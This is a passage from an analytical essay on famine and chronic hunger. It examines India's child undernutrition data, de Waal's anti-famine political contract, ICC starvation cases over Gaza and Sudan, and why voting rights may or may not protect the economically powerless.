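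This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results on aid. Plümper and Neumayer found that food aid prevented more famine deaths in democracies, and the 2003 article on infant mortality found that aid reduced infant deaths only in democracies. If so, democracies should suffer more when aid stops. However, Gamso measured undernourishment, not deaths. A government may also be able to replace lost aid in an ordinary year but not during a famine, when it needs far more food. Malawi's government, which depended heavily on donors, was in that position in 2002.

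## Why do democracies that prevent famine tolerate chronic hunger?

Across countries, democracy is more clearly linked to fewer famine deaths than to fewer deaths of young children. Similarly, India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since independence, but nearly a third of its children under five are too short for their age.

### India's record on undernutrition

Surveys of child undernutrition use three main measures. Stunting means low height for age and builds up over years. Wasting means low weight for height and usually reflects recent hunger or illness. Underweight means low weight for age and can result from stunting or wasting.

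India's main data source is the National Family Health Survey. The latest round ran from May 2023 to December 2024, and the government released the first results in May 2026, according to NDTV's *India has recorded progress in health, nutrition and social development*. The figures below come from eHealth's *NFHS-6 Top Insights*.

| Children under five | 2019–21 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Stunted | 35.5% | 29.3% |
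| Underweight | 32.1% | 31.8% |
| Wasted | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| Severely wasted | 7.7% | 5.2% |

Stunting in India has fallen substantially over the long term. *Development in transition* (Goyal and Acharya, 2026) puts the rate at about 48 per cent in 2005–06, when 42.5 per cent of children were underweight. Wasting has hardly changed. The national rate in an ordinary year is 19 per cent, nearly two-thirds of the IPC's famine threshold for wasting, although India's death rate is only about a tenth of the famine level.

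Anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells or of the haemoglobin in them, is even more common. A separate government survey found it in nearly 56 per cent of women of reproductive age and 41.8 per cent of children aged one to four, compared with about 22 per cent of men aged 20 to 59 (Bajeli-Datt, 2026, *Over half of India's reproductive-age women are anaemic*). About three-quarters of the cases were mild.

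In 2019–21 the figures were 57 per cent for women and 67.1 per cent for children. Much of the apparent improvement among children may come from changes in method, because the earlier survey used finger-prick blood and included younger babies, while the new one used blood from a vein. Surya and Chandrashekar point out in *New anaemia data raise questions over progress of Anaemia Mukt Bharat* that the rate among women has barely moved despite a national government programme against anaemia since 2018.

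### India's ordinary deaths and China's famine

The best-known attempt to weigh chronic deprivation against famine is a short calculation by Dreze and Sen. In 1986 India had about 12 deaths per 1,000 people and China about 7. If India's 781 million people had died at the Chinese rate, the number of deaths each year would have been lower by

*(12 − 7) ÷ 1,000 × 781 million ≈ 3.9 million*

The highest estimate that Dreze and Sen used for the Chinese famine of 1958–61 was 29.5 million deaths. They concluded that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that every eight years or so the difference added up to more deaths than the whole famine.

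The result depends on which famine toll and which Chinese death rate one uses. The demographer Judith Banister thought official statistics missed some deaths in China, and put the 1984 rate at 8 per 1,000. Using that rate would reduce India's extra deaths to about 3.1 million a year.

| Deaths in the Chinese famine | Years for India to match it, China at 7 per 1,000 | Years for India to match it, China at 8 per 1,000 |
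|---|---|---|
| 16.5 million | 4 | 5 |
| 23 million | 6 | 7 |
| 29.5 million | 8 | 9 |
| 45 million | 12 | 14 |

On any of these figures, India's ordinary deaths would have exceeded the famine's death toll within 15 years. But the calculation has weaknesses that using a different death toll would not fix.

A crude death rate depends on how many old people and infants a country has. By the early 2020s, China's crude rate was higher than India's because its population had aged, even though Chinese people still lived several years longer on average. Comparing crude rates would now make India appear to be saving lives relative to China. A sounder method would apply China's death rate at each age to India's population. For the 1980s, this would probably still have shown a large gap, since life expectancy was in the mid-50s in India and at least ten years higher in China.

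The comparison also uses two different baselines. The famine toll counts deaths above China's own earlier rate, while the Indian figure counts deaths above China's rate. Measured against its own earlier rate, India would have no excess deaths. China is still a reasonable standard if India could have matched it, which seems possible because the two countries had been similarly poor. But the gap between their death rates includes deaths from bad water and a lack of clinics as well as from hunger.

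These deaths are not an unavoidable result of democracy. Dreze and Sen note that Kerala, an Indian state with elections and a lively press, had achievements comparable to China's. Kerala had long provided public services and, unlike most of India at the time, distributed subsidised food in villages as well as towns.

China's own gains came from similar policies and owed little to a richer diet. Grain output per head barely changed, averaging 301 kg in 1955–57 and 305 kg in 1975–77, but life expectancy rose from the low 40s to the high 60s over roughly that period. China had more than twice as many doctors per person as India and spread them more evenly between towns and villages.

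Nothing obliged the Chinese government to keep this up. After the economic reforms of 1979, the share of rural production brigades offering cooperative health insurance fell from 90 per cent in 1977 to about 34 per cent in 1985. The number of village medical workers fell by almost two-thirds. Incomes grew quickly, but the long fall in death rates stopped and may have reversed. Better recording of deaths could explain part of that change. China's committed rulers had reduced chronic deprivation faster than India's elected ones, but Chinese villagers could not use elections to defend their gains.

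### Reported starvation in Kalahandi

Newspapers sometimes cover chronic hunger, but the coverage may change little. Kalahandi, a district in western Orissa (now Odisha), became known across India in the 1980s for starvation deaths and families selling their children. Currie's thesis, *Food Crisis, Administrative Response and Public Action* (1993), described extensive media attention. India Together's *Worst in a Hundred Years* recalls newspaper pictures of bone-thin people and exhausted women lying with their children at railway stations. Fourteen years after Currie's thesis, Banik's *Starvation and India's Democracy* (2007) still used the district to show how much worse India handles this "silent emergency" than conspicuous disasters.

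According to Down To Earth's *Death by starvation*, Kalahandi grew more food than it needed until the early 1960s and sent rice to Bengal during the famine of 1943. In the later hunger crisis, the government's subsidised grain shops lost trade because people had no money to spend in them, which fits Sen's account of entitlement failure well.

The state government did respond to the bad publicity. In a later article on starvation deaths in Orissa, *Poverty, Inequality, and Democracy*, Banik describes the typical response as "short-term, ad hoc, populist, and clientelistic". By clientelistic he means that politicians hand out help in return for support. Such help can get a family through one bad season without making it safer in the next.

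One reason may be that newspaper reports of hunger reached few voters in the affected state. Orissa sold fewer than two newspapers per 100 people in the period that Besley and Burgess studied, so readers elsewhere in India probably learned more about Kalahandi from the press than many voters in Orissa did.

Officials can also dispute the cause of each death. A badly undernourished person usually dies of an infection, so the authorities can blame the disease, much as officials in Bihar reclassified starvation deaths as suicides in 1967. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in the state of Jharkhand after her family lost its ration card. Her mother said she had starved, but officials blamed malaria. That November, Stalin K complained in *A malnourished democracy* (2017) that starvation deaths made headlines while the everyday neglect behind them went unseen. An argument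 about the cause of one death can easily replace one about why so many families are close to starving.

Banik also studied Purulia, a poor and drought-prone district in neighbouring West Bengal with a better record. As with Bihar and Maharashtra, results differed greatly under the same national institutions. Kalahandi is an extreme case, chosen because it was notorious. Nobody knows how many more people would have died there without press coverage.

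### Why slow harm goes unpunished

Dreze and Sen point out that deaths from regular hunger are visible mainly in statistics. Chronic hunger does not begin on a particular day. Cole and colleagues found that Indian voters react to the past year's weather and disregard earlier years. A death rate that is the same as last year's gives these voters nothing new to react to.

Politicians also pay less attention to chronic hunger than to acute crises. UNICEF counted 2,005 questions about nutrition in India's national parliament between 2000 and 2021, about 4 per cent of the total. That is roughly 90 a year for the whole country, whereas Maharashtra's legislators alone asked nearly 700 about the drought in 1973.

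Blame for chronic hunger is also harder to assign than blame for failing to send relief in a drought. Stunting has many causes, including the mother's health in pregnancy, repeated infections and a poor diet. In The Wire's *India’s growth story has a child nutrition problem*, the nutrition researcher Purnima Menon says much of the stunting in South Asia occurs because children are born too small. A four-year-old's height may therefore reflect a pregnancy that began under a different government. Responsibility for health, water and food is also split between the national government, the states and local councils, so each can blame the others.

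No government can fix chronic hunger before the next election, either. Famine relief can begin within weeks and end with the next good harvest, but India took 18 years to reduce stunting by about 19 percentage points.

Healy and Malhotra's finding that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness helps explain why voters give so little credit for preventing chronic hunger. People know when they have received relief, but they may never find out that an earlier investment kept their homes from flooding. Similarly, parents may never learn that their child grew normally because the mother was well nourished in pregnancy.

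What Sen calls famine prevention is closer to relief than to preparedness in how voters experience it. Maharashtra opened its public works after the drought had come, and labourers collected their wages knowing what they would have faced without them. Voters could therefore reward the government for a benefit they had seen. Healy and Malhotra studied a rich country and mostly sudden disasters, so the parallel between their findings and Indian hunger is suggestive at best.

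Finally, people who have always been undernourished may not see undernourishment as a problem that anyone could solve. A stunted child does not stand out in a village where many children are short, and mild anaemia can feel like ordinary tiredness. Sen often cited a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. He also pointed out that people in Kerala report more illness than people in Bihar, despite living much longer. More schooling and better access to doctors probably make people more aware of illness, which would mean that places with the worst health can have the least demand for improving it.

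Children, who suffer most from stunting, cannot vote at all. They depend on adults who may have grown up in the same condition.

### How campaigners made hunger political

Chronic hunger can still become a political issue. In April 2001 the People's Union for Civil Liberties, an Indian human rights group, petitioned the Supreme Court over hunger in drought-stricken Rajasthan, while the government held tens of millions of tonnes of grain in its warehouses. The group argued that the constitutional right to life included a right to food.

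In November 2001 the court ordered the government to treat the benefits of eight existing food programmes as legal entitlements. It also told every state to provide cooked lunches in government primary schools within six months. Many states missed the deadline, but the court kept the case open for years and appointed commissioners to monitor them. School meals eventually reached more than 100 million children.

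The Right to Food campaign, which formed around the case, succeeded partly by making chronic hunger look more like a famine. Full warehouses near hungry villages made a striking news story and left little doubt about who was responsible. A cooked lunch was a simple remedy, and parents could tell whether the school had served it.

Elected politicians had already learned that school meals could be popular. Tamil Nadu's chief minister, M. G. Ramachandran, greatly expanded them in 1982, and later governments of both main parties in the state kept them.

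School meals, however, come too late to prevent most stunting, because much of the damage occurs in the first 1,000 days after conception, which Down To Earth's *Don't waste the future* (2026) identifies as the crucial period for nutrition. The meals may still help the next generation. Chakrabarti, Scott and colleagues (2021) found in *Intergenerational nutrition benefits of India's national school feeding program* that children were taller for their age if their mothers had grown up where free school meals were widely available. They estimated that the programme was associated with 13 to 32 per cent of the improvement in Indian children's height between 2006 and 2016. Other differences between the mothers could account for some of this. Even if the whole effect is real, it appears more than a decade after the meals, when hardly any voter would connect the two.

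Parliament went further with the National Food Security Act of 2013, which entitles up to three-quarters of rural people and half of urban people to cheap grain, usually 5 kg a month each. Shrinivas, Baylis and Crost estimate in *Food Transfers and Child Nutrition* (2025) that the resulting expansion of subsidised food prevented stunting in about 1.8 million children. India still has tens of millions of stunted children.

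The Act mainly guarantees grain. The Wire reports that families in most states still have to buy pulses, vegetables and milk in the market. In the latest survey, only 15.3 per cent of children aged 6 to 23 months had an adequate diet, although the test is strict and based on the variety of food and number of meals in a single day. The government told India's Parliament that it had revised the Act's nutrition standards for young children and mothers in 2023 because the old ones dealt largely with calories.

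The Act brought no clear electoral reward. The Congress government that passed it lost the 2014 election badly. Many other issues mattered, and most states had not yet put the Act into effect, but the result can't have encouraged other politicians to spend heavily on nutrition.

Surveys can also turn a constant harm into an event. When the government published a national nutrition survey in 2019, members of parliament asked ten questions about it in the next session, according to UNICEF. Within two days of the release of new anaemia figures in November 2026, the Congress party's president, Mallikarjun Kharge, was using them to attack the government's record, according to The New Indian Express' *Where is the accountability?* (2026). Anaemia had been about as common among women the week before, but the opposition had no new figure to quote.

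### Food policy as Indian democracy declines

This reliance on official figures matters more if other sources of criticism are getting weaker. On V-Dem's 0-to-1 scale of liberal democracy, India fell from 0.57 in 2013 to 0.34 in 2020. V-Dem's 2021 report reclassified the country as an "electoral autocracy", citing pressure on the media and civil society in particular. The Indian government rejects these ratings, which rely heavily on expert judgement. National elections also remain competitive enough that Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority in 2024 and needed allies to stay in office.

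So far, the decline has not brought cuts in food aid. The government handed out extra free grain during the Covid-19 pandemic and made the grain under the Food Security Act free in 2023. That November, it extended the free supply to 794 million people for another five years. Modi had announced the extension at a state election rally, which suggests that elections still give politicians a strong reason to hand out food that voters can see.

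The evidence on information is less reassuring. The first results of the latest National Family Health Survey contained no figures on anaemia. South First's *Suppressing data* reports that the government dropped 43 indicators and added 13, and that the health ministry had already disputed the previous survey's finding of a sharp rise in anaemia among children. Health officials told The Pioneer, in *NFHS-6 indicators not omitted* (2026), that finger-prick tests were unreliable and that another survey would provide better data. Their argument about the tests was sound, since blood from a vein generally gives more accurate results. The new figures did appear, but the government's critics had to wait almost six months for them.

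India has also had no large famine since 2013, but this is weak evidence that democracy protected it. India is much richer than it was in 1973 and has enormous grain reserves, so it might have avoided famine under almost any government.

India's longer record is more informative because the country faced both famine and everyday hunger with the same elections, newspapers and parties. These were much better at forcing action on famine. Famine ends in deaths that are hard to ignore, and a few months of wages and grain can prevent many of them. Many other slow harms have more in common with stunting or anaemia than with famine. Success against famine is therefore weaker evidence that democracies can stop slow disasters in general than people often assume.

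## Why do some governments treat preventing famine as a binding duty?

Elections and newspapers pushed Indian governments to act on famine, yet Malawi and Niger had famines under elected governments. De Waal attributes the difference to history. In *Social-Contract and Deterring Famine* (1996), he argued that Sen's observation about democracy holds only in India, because Indians had turned freedom from famine into a right and made it a test of any government's legitimacy. He calls this an anti-famine political contract, under which a government that allows famine expects to be punished.

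### A contract or a commitment

De Waal (1997, quoted by Rubin) defined a contract to prevent famine as the result of a popular movement claiming a new right and "forcing a reluctant government to comply with its claims". Sen's argument depends on voters blaming the government for a famine. De Waal adds that they will blame it only if someone has already persuaded them that famine is the government's fault.

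De Waal later distinguished a political contract to prevent famine from a commitment. A dictator can promise to prevent famine and run good relief programmes, but the people cannot hold the dictator to that promise. The British Famine Codes were a commitment by this test, since officials in Bengal could ignore them in 1943. Elections alone do not create a contract. In *Democratic Political Process and the Fight Against Famine* (2000), he concluded that the value of democratic institutions depends on which political coalitions form and what strategies they use.

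De Waal writes in the World Peace Foundation's *How can famines be ended?* that in India a member of parliament could lose an election for failing to prevent starvation, a journalist could win an award for uncovering it, and a civil servant could earn promotion by organising good relief. The ambitious district collectors of Maharashtra in 1973 fit the description of the civil servant well.

The theory may also explain why India tolerates stunting. No movement made stunting a national scandal before independence, and the Right to Food campaign began trying to do something similar only in 2001.

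### How Indian nationalists made famine a scandal

Famine had long been one of the nationalists' complaints against British rule, but the Bengal famine of 1943 made it central to their case. Siegel's *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* describes how the nationalists made that case while many of their leaders were in prison. The British had arrested nearly 60,000 Congress leaders and activists after the party demanded in August 1942 that Britain leave India.

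Officials blamed the famine on flood, cyclone and drought, while nationalists blamed the government. Late in 1943, Indian students at Cambridge published *The Man-Made Famine*, a pamphlet by Jyoti Basu, a law student who later became chief minister of West Bengal. Basu wrote that Indians were demanding "food and freedom" and that only the imprisoned Congress leaders could prevent another famine. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, called the famine "the final judgment on British rule in India". Censors confiscated leaflets and tried to suppress a Communist weekly for printing horrifying pictures, but photographs, plays and charity appeals spread the news across the country.

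The campaigners simplified the story by playing down the role of Bengal's own ministry, which was made up of Indian politicians chosen through provincial elections. Fazlul Huq had won office in 1937 promising rice and lentils for all. The ministry that replaced his in 1943 refused to declare a famine and gave one of its wealthy supporters sole rights to deal in rice. Siegel notes that the further campaigners were from Bengal, the less they dwelt on these local failures and the more they blamed the empire.

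The Bengal famine is only weak evidence for de Waal's argument that elections without a political contract are not enough to prevent famine. The province's elected ministry faced voters and still failed, but few Bengalis could vote, and the ministry controlled neither the ships nor the army.

It is also hard to show that the nationalists' campaign saved lives after 1947. India's new leaders had staked their reputation on ending famine, but they had also gained the power to tax, borrow and import, which could itself explain better relief. Bihar in 1966–67 is a difficult case for de Waal's argument, because relief came slowly there despite the same nationalist history. The late declaration of famine suggests that a political contract can encourage governments to deny famine as well as relieve it, since the contract makes it scandalous to admit that one is happening.

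### Prevention without a contract

The governments of Botswana, Zimbabwe and Kenya all averted famine during severe droughts in the early 1980s. Munemo (2012) compared their methods in *Domestic Politics and Drought Relief in Africa*.

| | Botswana, 1982–90 | Zimbabwe, 1982–84 | Kenya, 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could voters choose another party? | Yes, but the same one always won | Yes | No |
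| Main relief for adults | Paid public works | Free food | Free food |
| Share of rural people it reached | About 20% | 37% at the peak | Nearly 10% at the peak |
| Who ran it | Village committees and technical officers | Local members of the ruling party | Officials who reported to the president |

Botswana is only a partial exception to the rule that prevention requires democracy. It held contested elections, although one party governed from independence until 2024. During the drought, the government gave free food to more than 556,000 people a year, including schoolchildren, pregnant women and the destitute. It paid over 90 per cent of the cost, so foreign donors had little power over the programme.

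Kenya is a clearer exception. President Daniel arap Moi had made it a one-party state in 1982. When the rains failed, his government spent more than 150 million dollars importing about half a million tonnes of maize and fed over 930,000 rural people a month. His officials had complete discretion over who received the food. Munemo also lists Tanzania and Cape Verde, both one-party states for many years, among the African countries that responded to drought with their own relief programmes.

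Munemo argues that a ruler's security determines the form of relief. Secure rulers can consider efficiency and tend to choose public works, while insecure ones prefer free food because they can use it to win support. This fits poorly with both Sen's and de Waal's arguments, because of the three governments, the one with the least reason to fear losing office ran its programme best. However, Munemo compares only governments that provided relief, so the comparison does not explain why others let people starve.

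A ruler who uses relief to win support can also withhold it as punishment. Zimbabwe's ruling party handed out rations at events that were effectively party rallies. In early 1984, during a campaign against armed dissidents, the army cut off food to much of Matabeleland South, where most people supported the opposition.

Ethiopia shows the same danger on a larger scale. A rebel coalition took power in 1991 after defeating a military regime that had used food as a weapon. According to de Waal, the coalition's government averted famine in 2015 by acting promptly when the country had its worst food shortfall ever. It faced little threat from voters, since the coalition and its allies won every seat in parliament that year. Brookings does, however, count a famine under the coalition in 2000. In November 2020, war broke out between the federal government and the leaders of the northern region of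 Tigray. The government restricted supplies to the region, and by mid-2021 the IPC estimated that about 350,000 people were in its catastrophe phase, a figure the government disputed.

A government without a contract can prevent famine, sometimes very effectively. De Waal's distinction is more useful for predicting whether the protection will last and whether it will cover people the government dislikes.

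### Donors who do not answer to the hungry

De Waal thinks a contract is hard to build where relief comes from abroad. If foreign agencies feed the victims, a government loses less support by neglecting them, and the victims cannot vote the agencies out. In *Famine Crimes* (1997), he argued that relief agencies ignored the political causes of famine, partly because emergencies helped them raise money. He also thought their work helped the generals and dictators responsible escape blame.

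De Waal's strongest example is Somalia. At the end of 2010, IPC analysts predicted precisely where and when famine would occur. Donors cut aid anyway, because American anti-terrorism law made it a crime to let supplies reach al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. The United States found a way around the law only after the United Nations had declared a famine. De Waal says the delay lasted ten months and that 250,000 deaths could have been prevented without it. That is probably too high, since the best-known estimate of the famine's entire toll is about 258,000. But the delay did cause deaths, and Somalis had no way to punish anyone in Washington for them.

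Donors have nevertheless saved many lives. De Waal accepts that famine deaths fell sharply once aid agencies expanded and got better at treating malnourished children and providing clean water. Agencies also learned from Somalia and adopted a policy of acting early there, even if a warning might prove false. He believes this helped prevent another famine in 2017. But donors can withdraw aid for reasons unrelated to need, as the steep cuts since 2022 have shown.

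Rubin uses Malawi's 2002 famine to argue that even a contract between a government and its citizens may not be enough to prevent famine. Devereux and Tiba had said that Malawi had no such contract, but Rubin points out that the constitution requires the state to ensure access to food. Ministers resisted closing the state's grain-trading corporation because they feared public anger, and by February 2002 the vice-president was publicly describing babies dying on their mothers' backs in queues for maize. After the scandal over the grain reserve, the president replaced the agriculture minister and the Anti-Corruption Bureau investigated it. In Rubin's view, Malawi's leaders cared about famine but could not act without donors' money.

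This evidence shows that food was a major political issue in Malawi, but it does not meet de Waal's definition. Rubin does not identify a popular movement that had forced the government to accept a right to protection from famine, and a constitutional clause is closer to a commitment than to what de Waal describes. Voters did not clearly punish the governing party either. Its share of the presidential vote fell from 52 per cent in 1999 to about 36 per cent in 2004, but its candidate still won, and the party had also split over who should succeed the president.

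Rubin's point about money is stronger, since a contract cannot supply grain a government is unable to afford. De Waal's theory risks the same circularity as Sen's "functioning democracy", because one can always say after a famine that the contract was missing. Researchers could avoid this by asking beforehand whether a movement had won the right and whether any politician had lost office for violating it.

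### Grading famine crimes

Perhaps a court can punish those responsible for a famine when its victims cannot. In 2003 the lawyer David Marcus divided governments' responsibility for famine into four degrees and argued that the first two should be international crimes.

| Degree | What the government does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| First: intent | Uses starvation to destroy a population | Nazi plan to starve 30 million people in the eastern Soviet Union |
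| Second: recklessness | Causes famine and continues after learning of it | China, 1959–60 |
| Third: indifference | Could help but chooses not to | Britain's war cabinet and Bengal, 1943 |
| Fourth: incapacity | Is too weak, incompetent or corrupt to respond | Malawi, 2001–02 |

The boundaries between the degrees are blurred. In *The end of famine?*, De Waal (2017) writes that the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s began with ruthless collectivisation, but that Stalin intensified it to punish Ukrainians once he saw its effects. That would move it from the second degree to the first. De Waal dates all the genocidal famines that killed at least 100,000 people to between about 1915 and 1950. In more recent cases, such as Yemen, he sees recklessness rather than intent to exterminate.

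Recklessly causing famine is difficult to prosecute because armies have long been allowed to besiege their enemies. German generals who enforced the siege of Leningrad, where a million people died, successfully argued at Nuremberg that hunger was a by-product of lawful tactics. Defendants can also argue that nobody can prove which deaths they caused. Tribunals in Cambodia and Ethiopia considered charges related to famine, but prosecutors chose to pursue direct killings instead, which were easier to prove.

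The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally starve civilians as a method of warfare. The crime is depriving them of things they need to survive. De Waal explains in *What Mass Starvation Tells Us about World Peace* that these can include medicine, clean water and shelter. The original ban applied only to international armed conflicts, although most modern famines occur in civil wars. Member states agreed in 2019 to extend it to civil wars, but the change binds only states that ratify it.

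In May 2018 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2417, which condemned starvation as a method of warfare. It also asked the Secretary-General to alert the Council when a conflict threatened to cause famine. The resolution gives the Council better warning but does not oblige it to act, and any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

### The ICC cases in 2026

In November 2024, ICC judges issued the court's first arrest warrants alleging starvation, against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. According to IsraelInfo's *Почти невыездной премьер*, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both men were responsible for using starvation as a method of warfare in Gaza between 8 October 2023 and 20 May 2024. They rejected the prosecutor's request to add a charge of extermination. Netanyahu has called the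 allegation of a deliberate starvation policy "ridiculous".

Two years later the case had barely moved. In August 2026 prosecutors had still not asked judges to confirm the charges, which is the next step towards a trial. Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (2026) criticised the delay. Israel has not joined the ICC and denies its jurisdiction. In April 2025 appeal judges ordered a lower chamber to reconsider that objection, and the question was still open in November 2026. That month, Ioannidis's *The court that forgot the law* (2026) argued, among other criticisms, that the court had relied on Palestine being a state without deciding whether it was one. Member states also removed the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in 2026 over misconduct allegations that he denies.

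The International Criminal Court has no police and depends on its members to make arrests. Netanyahu flew over several member states on his way to Washington in July 2026, according to Justice in Conflict's *Obligations, up in the Air?* (2026). In October the United States imposed sanctions on the court and gave American companies six months to stop doing business with it, according to Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). The following month an American judge barred the government from punishing Americans who give the court evidence, according to Hurowitz's *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (2026). ICC judges lost a separate attempt to block the sanctions.

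Efforts to hold anyone accountable have achieved even less in Sudan. In July 2026, ICC prosecutors reported progress on crimes in El Fasher, a city that had been in famine, but said that the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that besieged it, had not cooperated (statement carried in allAfrica's *Sudan*, 2026). The same month, Capacci wrote in *Sudan* (2026) that nobody had yet been prosecuted for any crime committed in the war since April 2023.

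### Can a court replace voters?

Courts and voters can punish different failures. Voters can remove a government for being careless or incompetent, without proof of intent. Marcus would leave those failures, his third and fourth degrees, outside criminal law. But a court can in principle protect people who have no vote, including those whom an elected government starves in a war.

Courts are also too slow to stop a famine in progress. A famine can kill most of its victims within a year, and after two years judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) had not settled whether they could hear the case against Netanyahu and Gallant. Prosecution may still deter future commanders, but there have been too few cases to tell. It can also harm the people it is meant to help. When the ICC issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009, his government expelled 13 aid agencies from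 Darfur.

De Waal thinks prosecutions need the support of a public campaign that makes starvation as shameful for politicians and generals as the campaign against rape in war tried to make sexual violence. Indian nationalists did something similar in the 1940s, but they won control of a state whose citizens could later vote its leaders out. A worldwide campaign would still have to rely on governments to arrest one another's leaders.

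## Do votes protect people with little economic power?

People can have two kinds of leverage over a government. Voters can threaten to remove it from office. A government that needs people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers also loses output, revenue or security when they starve. Most people in modern democracies have both kinds of leverage, which makes it hard to tell which one protects them. Ireland in the 1840s, Bengal in 1943 and Gaza in 2025 are easier to interpret, because the hungry had almost no say in choosing the government that controlled their food supply.

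### Ireland and Bengal

In 1845 a blight began destroying the potatoes that about three million people in Ireland lived on. By the early 1850s about a million people had died and more than a million had emigrated. Ireland belonged to the United Kingdom, which had contested elections and a lively press. But fewer than 2 per cent of Irish people could vote, and Ireland had only a sixth of the seats in the House of Commons despite having nearly a third of the kingdom's population.

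London newspapers reported the deaths in Ireland, and the government knew how to prevent many of them. In July 1847 its soup kitchens were feeding about three million people a day. It closed them that autumn and passed the cost of relief to Irish ratepayers, while British taxpayers complained about what they had already spent. The poorest tenants had no vote and little economic power. Landlords had to pay the local poor tax on their smallest holdings, so they could save money by evicting the families who lived there. Universal suffrage would have given those families the vote, but British members of Parliament could still have outvoted Irish members by about five to one.

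A century later, Bengal had an elected assembly but no seats in the British Parliament, whose ministers controlled shipping. Only about an eighth of Bengalis could vote in provincial elections. Europeans, a tiny minority, held 25 of the assembly's 250 seats, and the ministry in office during the worst of the famine relied on their support. The war cabinet answered to British voters, who also depended on shipping for their food.

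Workers in Calcutta's factories and docks and on its railways received cheap rice because the government needed them for the war. Fishermen and farm labourers mattered much less to the war effort. Being needed can evidently protect people who have little political power, but in Bengal it protected only workers in essential jobs.

### Gaza, 2025–26

Gaza's residents depend on Israel to let in most of their food, and they cannot vote in Israeli elections. They also could not vote out Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, because there has been no Palestinian parliamentary election since 2006. About 18,000 of them had permits to work in Israel before the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, after which Israel cancelled the permits. For eleven weeks from early March 2025, Israel let in no supplies. Israel said it wanted to press Hamas to release its hostages and to stop the group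 from stealing aid.

In August the IPC confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate with reasonable evidence. The Food Security Cluster (2025), which coordinates aid agencies' work on food, reported that more than half a million people across the Gaza Strip were in the catastrophe phase and another 1.07 million in the emergency phase. The IPC Famine Review Committee called the famine "entirely man-made" and concluded it could be halted and reversed.

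Israel rejected the finding. Netanyahu called it a lie and said that Israel's policy was to prevent starvation. COGAT objected to the use of arm measurements and accused the IPC of relying on partial data from Hamas and ignoring the food that had entered. Child malnutrition fell significantly after a ceasefire in October 2025 allowed more food and nutrition services into the territory, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements* (2026). That drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that enough food was already getting in. But the ceasefire also made it safer to distribute food, so the improvement does not show how much harm the restrictions alone had done.

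The recovery has been fragile. In July 2026 the IPC credited it to less fighting and to Israel letting in more aid, but found that most of the 2.1 million residents were still not eating adequately (Arab News, *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile*, 2026). COGAT rejected that assessment too (Halabi, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*, 2026). By October bakeries were closing because less flour was coming through the crossings (deHahn, *Famine warnings return to Gaza*, 2026). At the end of November the United Nations expected 1.4 million people, 67 per cent of the population, to remain in a food crisis. *La ONU alerta* (Elia, 2026) named cuts in aid and the coming winter as the main threats.

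deHahn links Israel's decision to let in more food in 2025 to international pressure. Foreign governments could impose costs on Israel that Gaza's residents could not. Israeli voters could have done so as well, but they were not the ones going hungry, and they were at war with the group that ruled the territory. In this respect Gaza resembles southern Sudan in 1988.

### Why rulers gave poor people the vote

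A vote might still give little protection if it depends on some other kind of power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution, even though the new voters would use it to tax them.

In their model, a poor majority can overthrow the rich only in certain years, for example when it is well organised. The rich can offer money in those years, but poor people know that the payments will stop once the threat of revolt has passed. With the vote, they can keep taxing the rich even in years when they could not revolt.

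Suppose a poor person earns 1 a year and redistribution can raise that to 1.4 at most. A revolution would destroy a lot of wealth but leave each poor person with 1.25 in every later year. Let *q* be the chance that any given year brings a threat of revolution, and suppose people value each year 10 per cent less than the one before. In a year when revolution is possible, a promise to redistribute whenever the threat returns is worth as much as a steady yearly income of

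*1.4 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 0.4*

If the threat of revolt arises one year in five, the promise is worth 1.11. Poor people would do better by revolting, so the rich give them the vote, which brings them 1.4 every year. If the threat arises four years in five, the promise is worth 1.33, and the rich can prevent a revolt without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, brought in social insurance while banning that party.

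Britain fits the basic account reasonably well. It extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites Aidt and Jensen's finding that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 were associated with signs of a revolutionary threat. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed, especially to women's suffrage.

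The theory that governments gave people rights because they feared revolution differs from the theory that they did so because they needed people's labour. Unemployed people can threaten a revolution even if nobody needs their labour. The two sources of power overlap, though, because a general strike or a mutiny works only if the government needs the people taking part.

The model also assumes that the rich can never take the vote back. If that is right, the vote keeps its value after the threat that produced it has gone. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but they argue that people become harder to exclude once they can vote and have formed parties.

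### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are a rough test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He found at least limited support for three explanations: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, pays for security forces, and makes a country richer without the social changes that usually encourage democracy.

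Later research casts doubt on the size of the effect. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per head on three measures of democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning which found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

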